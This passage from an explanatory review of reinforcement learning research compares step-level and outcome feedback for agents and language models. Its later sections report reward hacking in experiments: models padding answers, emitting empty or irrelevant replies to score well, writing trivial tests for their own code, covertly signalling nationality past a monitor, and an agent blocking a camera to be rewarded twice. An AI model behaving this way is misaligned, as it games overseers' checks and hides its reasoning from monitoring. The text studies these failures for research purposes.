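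These numbers are factors in a bound, not predicted ratios of training times. The bounds describe worst cases and contain other terms that depend on m. The lower bound applies only after a number of attempts that grows with exp(H·r_max/m), which is about 26 billion for m = 1. In this example, the actual regret can't exceed 48 per attempt, because returns range from −24 to 24.

Du and colleagues also found in simulations that regret over 30,000 attempts fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. Each attempt had 100 steps, and r_max was 0.5.

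The formula may underestimate how well yes/no feedback would work with people, because it fixes the trainer's standard at a total of zero. A trainer who expected about 22 points would say yes to 88% of attempts worth 24 points and to 40% of those worth 21.6, so the feedback would distinguish the two policies well. People do seem to adjust their standards this way, as the volunteers who judged MacGlashan's virtual dogs did, but the algorithm would then have to account for a changing standard.

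### Why numerical sums hardly need dividing

When the agent receives sums, the number of segments appears in the bounds only inside a logarithm. Du and colleagues call this surprising, but a small calculation makes it plausible. In their model, each step's reward has its own random noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1, the total for 24 steps has a standard deviation of √24, or about 4.9. An agent that adds up 24 separate rewards gets a total with the same error. Since the aim is to choose the policy with the best total, the extra detail helps little. In the simulations, regret barely changed with the number of segments.

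### Equal and unequal segments

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends these results to tasks with too many states to list. It describes each state and action by a fixed set of features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The pattern stays the same, including when the agent must also learn how its actions change the state.

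The extension also lets the program choose where to cut each attempt. With yes/no feedback, every segment then adds its own exponential cost. If the segments have lengths ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on, the upper bound grows roughly with

√(e^(ℓ₁·r_max) + e^(ℓ₂·r_max) + …)

With r_max = 1, this expression is about 40 for four segments of six steps. It is about 1,800 for one segment of 15 steps and three of three steps, and nearly all of that comes from the long segment. For a fixed number of segments, the expression is smallest when they are equally long.

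The experimental results match the theory in direction. In simulated attempts of 24 steps, using more segments reduced regret substantially when the feedback was yes/no, but only mildly when it was a sum. With four or six segments, regret was lowest when the segments were equal in length and generally rose as the lengths became more uneven.

They are a weak test of the exponential factor, however, because r_max was only 0.1, so the factor falls only from 3.3 with one segment to 1.05 with 24. The task used to compare equal and unequal segments also had no natural stages, so a program could not have gained by cutting between them. The same two actions were best in every state, and no action affected which state came next. The paper leaves open whether equal segments are best or only look best under its method of proof. A person judging a drive might still find it easier to rate one junction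 or one parking manoeuvre than a fixed number of seconds.

### A theorem that outcomes are enough

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied an agent that learns from a fixed record of earlier attempts. The record contains the reward for every step under process supervision, but only each attempt's total under outcome supervision. They proved that, under standard coverage assumptions, outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in H, the number of steps in an attempt. Polynomial factors such as H³ grow more slowly than exponentials such as 2^H, but they can still be large. For H = 24, H³ is 13,824 and 2^H is about 16.8 million.

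Their method turns totals into step rewards:

1. It splits the record into two halves.
2. On the first half, it finds the step rewards whose sums come closest to the recorded totals.
3. It uses these to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. It runs any standard algorithm that needs step rewards on the completed data.

Coverage is how well the record includes what a new policy would do. The coverage coefficient, C, is the largest ratio, across all actions in all states, of how often the new policy would take an action to how often the old policy took it. If a new policy would open a certain valve in 50% of attempts and the old one opened it in 10%, the ratio for that action is 5. If the old policy never opened it, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee.

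With n recorded attempts and totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most roughly proportional to

√(H³ · C · log|R| / n)

where |R| is the number of reward functions the program considers.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps, so the record need not contain whole attempts like those of the new policy, even though the trainer judged only whole attempts. Suppose that each of 24 steps offers two actions that don't affect the next state, that the old policy chose at random, and that the new policy always picks the first. The new policy is twice as likely as the old one to pick the first action on each step, so the ratio per step is 2. But the old policy had a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of producing the whole sequence, so the ratio for whole attempts is about 16.8 million. The theorem uses the ratio of 2 instead, but with an added factor of H³.

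### Why errors on single steps do not ruin the result

The fitted rewards might be too high on early steps and too low on later ones, so that the errors cancel in every recorded total. Jia and colleagues show that a new policy can't, on a large scale, collect the overrated steps without the underrated ones if the task has the Markov property, which means that what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

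Suppose every attempt crosses a bridge, with several routes to it and several routes onwards. In the recorded attempts, each common route to the bridge is followed by the same mixture of onward routes. If the fitted rewards overrated one route to the bridge by 5 points and were right about another, no single error on an onward route could make the totals right for both. The totals can therefore be right only if the rewards are wrong by about the same amount on every common route to the bridge, and by the opposite amount on every common route beyond it. Any new combination of these routes then has the right total too.

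The proof applies this argument to every state. States where the argument fails must be rare in the record, and a new policy can reach them at most C times as often.

The fitted rewards can therefore be wrong on every step and still rank policies correctly. An agent can learn from them, but they don't reliably show which step was a mistake.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how many extra attempts outcome supervision requires. For rewards between 0 and 1 on each step, the number of attempts needed grows as H⁴ under outcome supervision, where H is the number of steps, compared with a known lower limit of H³ under process supervision. For a 24-step task, the extra factor is 24. Their hard example has only one state per step and two actions, so the need for extra attempts doesn't come from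 exploring.

Du and colleagues found no such disadvantage for numerical sums, and their assumption of milder noise can explain the difference. In their model, the random error in a total grows with √H. Ren and Xie require only that the label lie between 0 and H and be correct on average, so its error can grow in proportion to H.

### When the equivalence fails

The exponential factor for yes/no feedback is consistent with the theorem, because Jia and colleagues assume that the record contains each total as a number. When they replace totals with a person's choices between two attempts, their bound gains a factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total. They attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry formula itself. Under that formula, a person almost always chooses the better attempt whether the gap is 15 points or 20, so it is hard to tell the two gaps apart from the person's choices.

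The theorem also assumes that the trainer cares about the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that the equivalence can fail completely when an attempt counts as a success only if every step succeeds. For example, if a lock opens only when all 24 of its switches are set correctly, about one random attempt in 16.8 million would succeed, and an agent would learn almost nothing from the failures. For H = 24, their bound implies that an agent needs at least about 4.2 million recorded attempts to bring its expected loss below one eighth, even though the coverage coefficient is no more than 2. If someone reported whether each switch was right, a single attempt would be enough to learn the correct settings.

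The proof also relies on different attempts passing through the same states. When a language model writes an answer word by word, the state is usually defined as all the text so far, so once two attempts differ, they never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single steps then amounts to coverage of whole attempts. Their result still holds, but the coverage coefficient may be extremely large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) considers a program that learns to check chains of reasoning instead of producing them. It derives that process supervision needs about n/ln n times fewer examples for a chain of n steps, which is 6.7 times fewer for 20 steps and 21.7 times fewer for 100.

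An agent that gathers its own data must also decide what to try. Chen and colleagues prove that totals are nearly as good as step rewards if some fixed mixture of behaviour could cover everything the agent's possible policies might do. Their algorithm needs about H times as many attempts as a comparable one with step rewards. They also construct two-step tasks that lack this condition, in which an agent with step rewards learns quickly but one with totals needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of features. Finally, they show that an agent can get stuck permanently if it first fits a reward model and then uses it to decide what to explore. Their algorithm instead estimates rewards and future returns together.

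### When step rewards change what the agent learns

All these results assume that the step rewards measure what the trainer wants. When designers add rewards for progress to a task that has only a final reward, they can change which policy is best. For example, human praise can lead an agent to repeat a loop of actions.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards without this risk, using a method called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

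F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When γ = 1, an agent that loops through three states with potentials 0, 3 and 5 gets extra rewards of +3, +2 and, on the way back to the start, −5, which add up to zero over a full lap. If the designer rewarded only the increases, the agent would gain 5 every lap and might never leave the loop.

Over a whole attempt, the extra rewards cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(start) if the final state has a potential of zero. This also holds when γ is below 1, once each reward is discounted. Every policy receives the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that if the extra reward for a move does not have this form, there are tasks in which it changes the best policy. The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a badly chosen potential can still slow learning by drawing the agent towards dead ends.

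Researchers often create step rewards automatically by letting an agent finish the task many times from a given point and averaging the outcomes. They may reward each step with its Q-value, the expected total reward from taking that action and then following some policy, or with its advantage, which is the Q-value minus the expected total from the state before the action. Jia and colleagues also prove that rewarding steps with the advantage of any policy preserves the best policy, but that rewarding them with Q-values may not. Shaping helps explain this result.

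Suppose turning left earns 0.6 now and nothing later, while turning right earns nothing now and 0.4 on the next step, so left is better. With Q-values as rewards, left still earns 0.6, but right earns 0.8, because the 0.4 is counted once for the turn and again for the next step. Using the advantage as the reward avoids this double counting. On average, the advantage equals the original reward plus the change in expected future reward, which is reward shaping with expected future reward as the potential.

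### Human error, labelling cost and tests without feedback

The theorems treat a trainer's errors as random, so that they average out over many judgements, but habitual errors accumulate. For example, a trainer who praises too readily, as most of Sophie's trainers did, would give longer attempts higher totals if they scored every step.

The gain also depends on the size of random errors. Du and colleagues assume that a sum over a short segment contains less noise than a sum over a long one. If a person's scores were randomly off by about 5 points regardless of segment length, one score for a whole attempt would be off by about 5, but the sum of 24 step scores would be off by about 24. Finer numerical feedback would then make the agent's estimate of the total worse.

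Labelling cost can also change the best choice of m. Du and colleagues describe the trade-off between more observations and more questions to people, but regret counts attempts, not judgements. Suppose that the trainer can give N yes/no judgements, so the agent gets N/m attempts. With H = 24 and r_max = 1, the lower bound in the 2026 extension makes the average loss per attempt proportional to

m · e^(12/m) / √N

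The numerator is about 163,000 for one segment, 80 for four, 33 for twelve and 40 for 24. On this rough calculation, judging every two steps is slightly better than judging every step, and judging whole attempts is far worse. The order reverses with numerical sums because the loss then grows with √m, which makes one score per attempt the best use of a limited number of judgements.

None of this work compares agents before and after their feedback ends. Regret measures losses while the feedback continues. The theorems about recorded attempts evaluate a finished policy that receives no more feedback, but the feedback never guided the agent's actions, so the agent had no guidance to lose. Under the noise that Du and colleagues assume, an agent that receives a numerical reward for every step can add up the rewards, so it has at least as much information as an agent that receives only the total.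 If frequent numerical feedback harms real agents, the cause must be something these models omit, such as a trainer's mistakes, an algorithm that uses the extra information badly, or help that changes what the agent does during training.

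## Do language models learn better when each reasoning step is judged?

Judging each step can make a language model's reasoning sounder and its training faster, but it has not reliably produced more correct answers than judging only the final answer. Step judgements help most clearly when a program uses them to choose among answers a model has already written. A model trained on them may learn to get good step scores without solving the problem. People labelled the steps in the founding studies of 2022 and 2023, but most newer methods use programs to do this.

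### How human labels become step scores

When a language model solves a problem, a step is usually one line or short paragraph of the solution. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model is trained only on whether final answers were right.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues collected step labels by asking people to find the first mistake in each solution. Annotators saw a school maths problem, a reference solution and a solution written by a language model. They marked the first step that was false or that made the right answer unreachable unless the model undid it. All earlier steps then counted as correct, and the marked step and all later ones as incorrect. If the first mistake in a seven-step solution is at step 5, one mark produces four "correct" labels and three "incorrect" ones.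 The annotators' marks on 1,560 solutions yielded 9,856 labels.

A second language model trains on these labels to predict, after each step, whether the solution is still correct. The probability it gives is the step's score. A program can use the scores in several ways:

- To rerank, it has the model write many complete solutions and picks the one with the best scores.
- To search, it has the model write several possible next steps, keeps the best one and continues from there.
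- To train, it uses the scores as rewards and changes the model's weights.

Reranking and search leave the model itself unchanged, so their benefit lasts only while the scorer is available.

### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Uesato and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. One version learned to imitate human-written solutions, which they count as process supervision. Another was given only five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. Each version wrote 96 solutions to every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one. People then checked the reasoning in 200 correct answers from each system.

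| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

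The two kinds of training produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model trained on final answers more often reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly answered 12, but in its reasoning it wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The last two rows of the table separate the effect of judging a model's steps from the effect of imitating solutions, because only the reward model differs between them. Human step labels reduced wrong answers by 0.7 percentage points and faulty reasoning by 0.9 points, or about two solutions in a sample of 200. The raters disagreed with each other by more than that. With the process reward model, the rate of faulty reasoning was 0.5% counting only mistakes that both raters saw, and 6.5% counting mistakes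 that either saw.

The outcome reward model did so well because it had apparently learned to check steps. Its step predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but they matched the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number. In other fields, a bad method may produce a highly rated result.

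*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports that current models sometimes reach correct answers to difficult science questions by guessing and then checking the guess. It conjectures, but does not test, that final-answer rewards encourage this because a correct guess earns the same reward as a derived answer. It suggests penalising guess-and-check during training.

### Picking an answer and training a model

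In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more human judgements. Their data set, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels for individual steps in solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. With process supervision, their system solved 78% of a representative sample of MATH test problems, significantly more than with outcome supervision. Carefully choosing which solutions people labelled also made the labels significantly more effective.

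"Solved" here means that the process reward model picked a correct answer from many that a language model had written. Picking answers this way does not train the model that wrote them, but it can raise accuracy. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on PRM800K and applied it to 1,024 answers per MATH problem from another model. A single answer from that model was correct 42.4% of the time. A majority vote raised this to 57.4%, and the process reward model raised it to 62.6%.

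A scorer that is good at choosing among a model's answers may still work poorly for training the model. Choosing only involves answers that the model would have written anyway, whereas in training the model can learn to exploit the scorer's errors, as with reward models trained on preferences.

The Chinese company DeepSeek met this problem while developing a reasoning model that it trained largely with rewards for correct final answers. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists process reward models among the project's unsuccessful attempts, for these reasons:

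- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- A model that trains against a learned scorer inevitably exploits it, and retraining the scorer costs computing time and complicates the whole procedure.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes process reward models as good at reranking responses and guiding a search, but concludes that their benefit in large-scale training is small relative to the extra computation. The report gives no scores for this comparison, and says that DeepSeek's failure with these models does not show that they can't work.

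### How summed scores reward padding

Reinforcement learning normally adds up rewards, so a model can raise its total by writing more steps if most steps earn a positive score. The invented example below compares three answers. The filler is six remarks such as "Let us consider the problem carefully", each scored 0.7.

| Answer | Scores of the solution steps | Score from filler | Sum | Worst step |
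|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no filler | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Correct, with filler | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, with filler | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, −0.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 | −0.6 |

When an algorithm adds up the scores for each step, a padded wrong answer can outscore a short correct one, even if the scorer identifies the mistake. The individual scores are reasonable, but the algorithm combines them badly. The same problem arises when human praise rewards an agent for walking in circles.

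Cheng and colleagues found this behaviour in practice. In one wrong solution from their training run, the first three steps only planned the work and the other six carried it out. Summing the scores made the planning steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, so the model was learning to plan without solving anything. Training with summed scores collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, the model averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

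They propose judging a solution by its worst step. Many programs already rerank answers this way, so the change makes training pursue the same goal as selection. To implement it, they replace each score rᵢ with

rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + e^(−r₂/T) + …)

and then add up the results as usual. T is a small positive number, which they set to 0.1. With scores of 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, nearly all the weight falls on the second step, so the new scores are about 0, −0.5 and 0. Each step is credited with its own new score and those that follow. The first two steps therefore receive −0.5, and the third receives 0.

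This removes the reward for padding, but it also loses some of the detail in step labels. The first step in the example was good, but it is penalized for the second. Cheng and colleagues defend this by arguing that the early steps led the model to the bad one. A wrong final answer similarly lowers the probability of every step before it.

The repair delayed exploitation but did not prevent it. Training was stable for more than 200 updates, but around the 270th, the step scores rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The model had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The scorer reads from left to right, so it could not take into account that no solution would follow. Judging an answer by its worst step does not prevent this, because an answer with no real steps has no bad step to mark down. In another variant, the algorithm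 compared scores in a way that penalised answers with many steps, and the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

### Step rewards against final-answer rewards

Cheng and colleagues also directly compared the two kinds of reward by training three small language models on about 8,000 maths problems. In one condition, a program rewarded only correct final answers. In another, the model received only step scores, combined by the worst-step rule. A third condition used step scores on all problems and added a final-answer reward on a tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

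| Model | Before training | Final-answer rewards | Step scores | Step scores plus some final-answer rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

(For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with step scores, the paper gives an average of 49.3%, but its five individual results average 48.3%.)

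Models trained on step scores alone performed about as well as models trained on final-answer rewards. On one benchmark, the models trained on step scores reached the same accuracy with only about 30% as many updates. This saves computation, but the comparison doesn't include the cost of the human labels needed to build the scorer.

Combining the two rewards worked best for all three models. The largest gain, to 53.3%, came almost entirely from one benchmark, where accuracy was 82.5% with both rewards and 60% with either alone. On the other four benchmarks, the three conditions averaged within one percentage point of one another. Cheng and colleagues also report each model's best saved version, which hides any decline later in training. This favours the models trained on step scores alone, because all of them eventually exploited the scorer.

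Adding final-answer rewards made training more stable, but the model could still exploit the rewards. In a run that gave the step scores double weight, the model suddenly began to write long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The program that checked answers accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. The step scorer missed the repetition too, because its training data contained nothing like it.

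### Can programs supply the step labels?

Human step labels are expensive, so many researchers score each step by how often the model reaches the right answer from there. *MM-PRM* (2025) calls this method Monte Carlo estimation.

This score measures how often the model reaches the correct answer after a step, which may differ from whether the step is right. If a step contains an arithmetic error but the model corrects it in six of eight continuations, the step scores 75%. A correct step that leads into a hard calculation might score only 25%. Chance also affects the score. With eight continuations, a step with a true value of 50% typically scores about 18 percentage points too high or too low. Labelling a ten-step solution this way takes 80 continuations.

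Results on ProcessBench show the weakness of Monte Carlo labels. The benchmark tests whether a scorer can find the first mistake in a maths solution or recognise that there is none. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two scorers built on the same seven-billion-parameter model. The one trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 out of 100, and the one trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 28.9. Scorers that also learned from a stronger model's judgements did much better, scoring up to 78.3.

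Other methods label steps without relying on how the solution ends. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a symbolic checker to build flawed solutions in which the position of the first error is known. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned scorer with a program that checks each step against a declared type. Persuasive wording can't raise the score from such a check, but a step can have the right form and still be the wrong step to take. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, favours methods that need no step labels and keep updating the scorer during training, which it credits with reducing exploitation of the scorer.

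Fan and colleagues went further and trained a step judge on nothing but final outcomes. Their method, TIPS, works as follows:

1. A language model reads a problem and a proposed solution, and writes out its thoughts about them.
2. It labels each step as valid or invalid, then gives a verdict on the whole solution.
3. It receives a reward of 1 if the final verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The step labels do not affect the reward.
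4. The algorithm compares several such reviews of the same solution and makes everything in the successful ones more likely, including their thoughts and step labels.

The method assumes that checking steps carefully is a good way to reach the right verdict. After training on 3,200 solutions, a four-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench. It scored higher than every other trained scorer in the comparison and two large commercial models that were only given instructions, GPT-5.4-Instruct (79.4) and Claude-4.7-Opus (79.3). The older reasoning model o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9, without special training.

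A mathematical argument explains when this should work. It measures information in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Given what the model knows before it starts to think, its written thoughts must contain at least

U − E − G

bits of information about which steps are correct. U is the initial uncertainty about whether the solution is right. E is the uncertainty of an event whose probability is the judge's error rate. G is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew which steps were correct. If U is 1 bit, the judge errs 5% of the time (E = 0.29) and G is 0.1, the thoughts must contain at least 0.61 bits. If G is 0.6, the minimum falls to 0.11. The formula concerns the thoughts, so it does not guarantee that the step labels written after them are accurate.

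The experiments support the argument about thoughts. When a model gave its labels without thinking first, training improved its ProcessBench score by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it thought first. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the failures, quickly became better at judging whole solutions, but its step labels peaked early and then got worse. It had apparently learned to recognise wrong solutions without locating the mistake.

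Better step labels also improved the choice of answers less than one would expect from the ProcessBench scores. When the four-billion-parameter judge picked one of eight answers, its pick was correct 73.3% of the time after training, up from 72.8% before. A perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. Fan and colleagues tested how well their model judges solutions, not whether another model would learn more from its step labels.

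### Long tasks with tools and searches

Step labels are harder to define when a language model takes actions such as searching for documents or using software. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* points out that no single action in such tasks is clearly right or wrong, so an action's worth usually has to be estimated from the eventual outcome. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which covers questions that require document search, the scorer has to check both that each step follows logically and that the retrieved passages support it. PRO-Step uses these scores to guide a search, then trains the model on comparisons drawn from it.

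Fan and colleagues got weaker results here than in maths. On a test of finding the first faulty step in a record of an agent's work, their three judges improved by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but the best found it only 49.1% of the time. One judge got worse on a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence. An agent often fails because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored without result, so there may be no single bad step to find. In the formula above, G is large. Final-answer rewards give the least information about what went wrong when tasks are long, but outcomes are also least able to supply good step labels for those tasks.

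### The safety argument for judging steps

Judging each step may be worthwhile even if it does not improve accuracy. Rewarding results encourages any method that produces them. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction, which could get more reward by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, the assistant gets no extra reward when an action later changes users' preferences.

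Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a strict version of this idea. An ordinary agent chooses an action to maximise

reward now + expected future rewards

whereas a MONA agent maximises

reward now + approval

The approval is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. Earlier actions get no credit for later rewards, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0, as in TAMER. The agent can still follow long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

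In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rewarded valid and correct tests, regardless of how thoroughly they covered the task. Suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the code earns 1.0 on easy tests and 0.6 on thorough ones. An ordinary agent is trained on the sum of both rewards, which is 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it learns to write easy tests. A MONA agent's reward for writing tests is 0.9 either way, so its training doesn't favor easy ones.

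The real agents behaved as this invented calculation predicts. Agents given ordinary training wrote trivial tests, then code that passed those tests but did badly on a separate set of good ones. MONA agents received less reward but wrote better code.

In the second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary agents learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. One agent described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. MONA agents did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality. In the third experiment, set in a small grid world, an agent could block a camera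 to be rewarded twice for a task it should have done once. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

Keeping later rewards from influencing earlier steps prevented the exploitation. Judging every step was not enough, because both kinds of agent received the same step feedback in each experiment.

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's approval with the outcome when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The agent again learned to covertly include nationality in its summaries, because doing so led to better decisions. Monte Carlo labels, the cheapest source of step labels, score a step in the same way. They may help a model reach correct answers, but they no longer reflect whether anyone approves of the method.

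An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned it. MONA also doesn't prevent exploitation within a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that looks up the expected test results. For these reasons, and because ordinary monitoring still catches most problems, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

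Language models supplied the approval in the first two experiments and a program supplied it in the third, so no people judged the steps. The safety argument depends on human overseers being able to recognise a sensible step, which remains untested.

### Results without the step scorer

Some of these studies did test models after removing the scorer. Uesato and colleagues compared versions of their model when a reward model chose among 96 answers, when a majority vote replaced the reward model, and when the model gave a single answer. The table shows the rates of wrong answers for four versions, all of which first learned to imitate human solutions.

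| Further training | Reward model chooses | Majority vote | Single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 22.3% | 41.1% |
| Rewards for final answers | 14.2% | 20.2% | 35.0% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | 12.7% | 17.8% | 31.2% |
| Scores from a process reward model | 12.9% | 17.6% | 34.4% |

Every version did worse without the reward model, which is unsurprising because choosing among 96 answers helps a lot. If there were a guidance effect, the model trained on step scores would do better than the others with this help and worse without it. The last two rows come closest to a fair comparison. Those two models were almost equal with the help and under a majority vote, but when each gave a single answer, the error rate of the one trained on step scores was 3.2 percentage points higher. This gap can't be attributed to the labels alone because the algorithms also differed. One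 chose whole solutions to train on, while the other built solutions step by step.

Cheng and colleagues also gave their models final tests without a scorer, allowing one answer per problem. Models trained with a score on every step did about as well as those trained with only final-answer rewards. Dense feedback therefore did not make the models worse at working without it, at least until they began to exploit the scorer.

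## Does dense supervision make models forget more or depend on help?

Dense supervision can make a language model forget more, but density alone is not the cause. Models that received a signal on every word lost older abilities in some experiments and kept them in others, depending on where the signal came from. The evidence that models come to depend on help is somewhat stronger. In one experiment, a model trained with constant hints did worse without them than a model that had never seen a hint. The dense signals in this research mostly come from worked examples or other language models, not from people judging the model's work, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about human trainers.

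### Fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on answers from another source, and every token is a target, so an answer of 500 tokens provides 500 targets. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program usually scores only the final result. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, has the model write a group of answers to the same question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It treats all the tokens in an answer alike.

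Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much models forget under the two methods. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on maths, chemistry questions or using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can in simulation. Both methods used the same questions. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks of abilities such as common sense and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. A single choice of settings could have favoured one method, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved.

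With reinforcement learning, scores on the older tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only with substantial forgetting. In maths, even small gains from fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of older abilities. In chemistry and tool use, the losses became steep as the model approached high accuracy.

This result would fit dense feedback weakening retention, but the two methods also differ in whose answers the model trains on, and fine-tuning never shows the model a wrong answer. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore compared four algorithms on the chemistry task. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Models trained on their own answers forgot less, whether or not they also learned from wrong ones.

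The algorithm that used only the model's own correct answers provides the best evidence about the effect of density. It makes every token of a correct answer more likely, just as fine-tuning does with an example, so its updates are equally dense. The model still kept its older abilities about as well as it did under GRPO.

However, the answers have to be fresh. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on a stored set of its own answers. At every practical learning rate, the model became worse at following instructions. This may be because each batch differs by chance from the model's average behaviour, so training on it changes the model slightly, and the stored answers gradually stop being typical of the model.

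### Distance from the original model

Shenfeld and colleagues explain forgetting by how far training moves the model, measured as the KL divergence between the original and trained models' answers on the new task. To study forgetting with little compute, they trained a small network to label any even handwritten digit with any even digit, and any odd one with any odd digit. The network had also learned to recognise items of clothing, and they measured how much of that skill it lost.

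Suppose the original network, when shown a 4, gives a probability of 40% to "4", 10% to "8" and 50% to odd digits. If every even digit earns a reward, the network can keep the same ratio between "4" and "8" and end up giving them 80% and 20%. Its KL divergence from the original network is then 1 bit. Training it on labels that are always "8" would be just as correct, but the divergence would be 3.3 bits.

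When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against this distance, both training methods fell on a single curve, which accounted for 96% of the variation in the digit task and 71% in the language models. They worked out which correct labels would move the network least, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore cause little forgetting if its targets stay close to what the model already does. The digit task can't isolate the effect of feedback density, though, because each image needs only one output, so a label and a reward both arrive once per attempt.

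Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, with rewards of only 1 or 0 and under some simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the original, which gives a reason why it stays close. They did not establish why moving further from the original policy on a new task should damage old abilities, and they tested only moderately sized models.

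### A signal on every token of the model's own answers

On-policy distillation combines dense feedback with on-policy training, which means training on behaviour that the agent itself produced. It uses two language models, a student and a teacher, and works as follows:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads it and computes, for each token, the probability that it would have written the same token at that point.
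3. The program gives each token a reward of log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. The algorithm makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −2.3. If the student gives it 20% and the teacher gives it 80%, the reward is +1.4. As in DAgger, the teacher evaluates the situations that the student reaches by itself.

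Thinking Machines Lab used this method to measure how much density speeds up learning. It first trained a model on maths for 70 reinforcement learning updates, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached the same level in fewer than 10 updates. But reinforcement learning had already found a successful strategy by trial and error, so the comparison measures how quickly a dense signal can pass on a known strategy.

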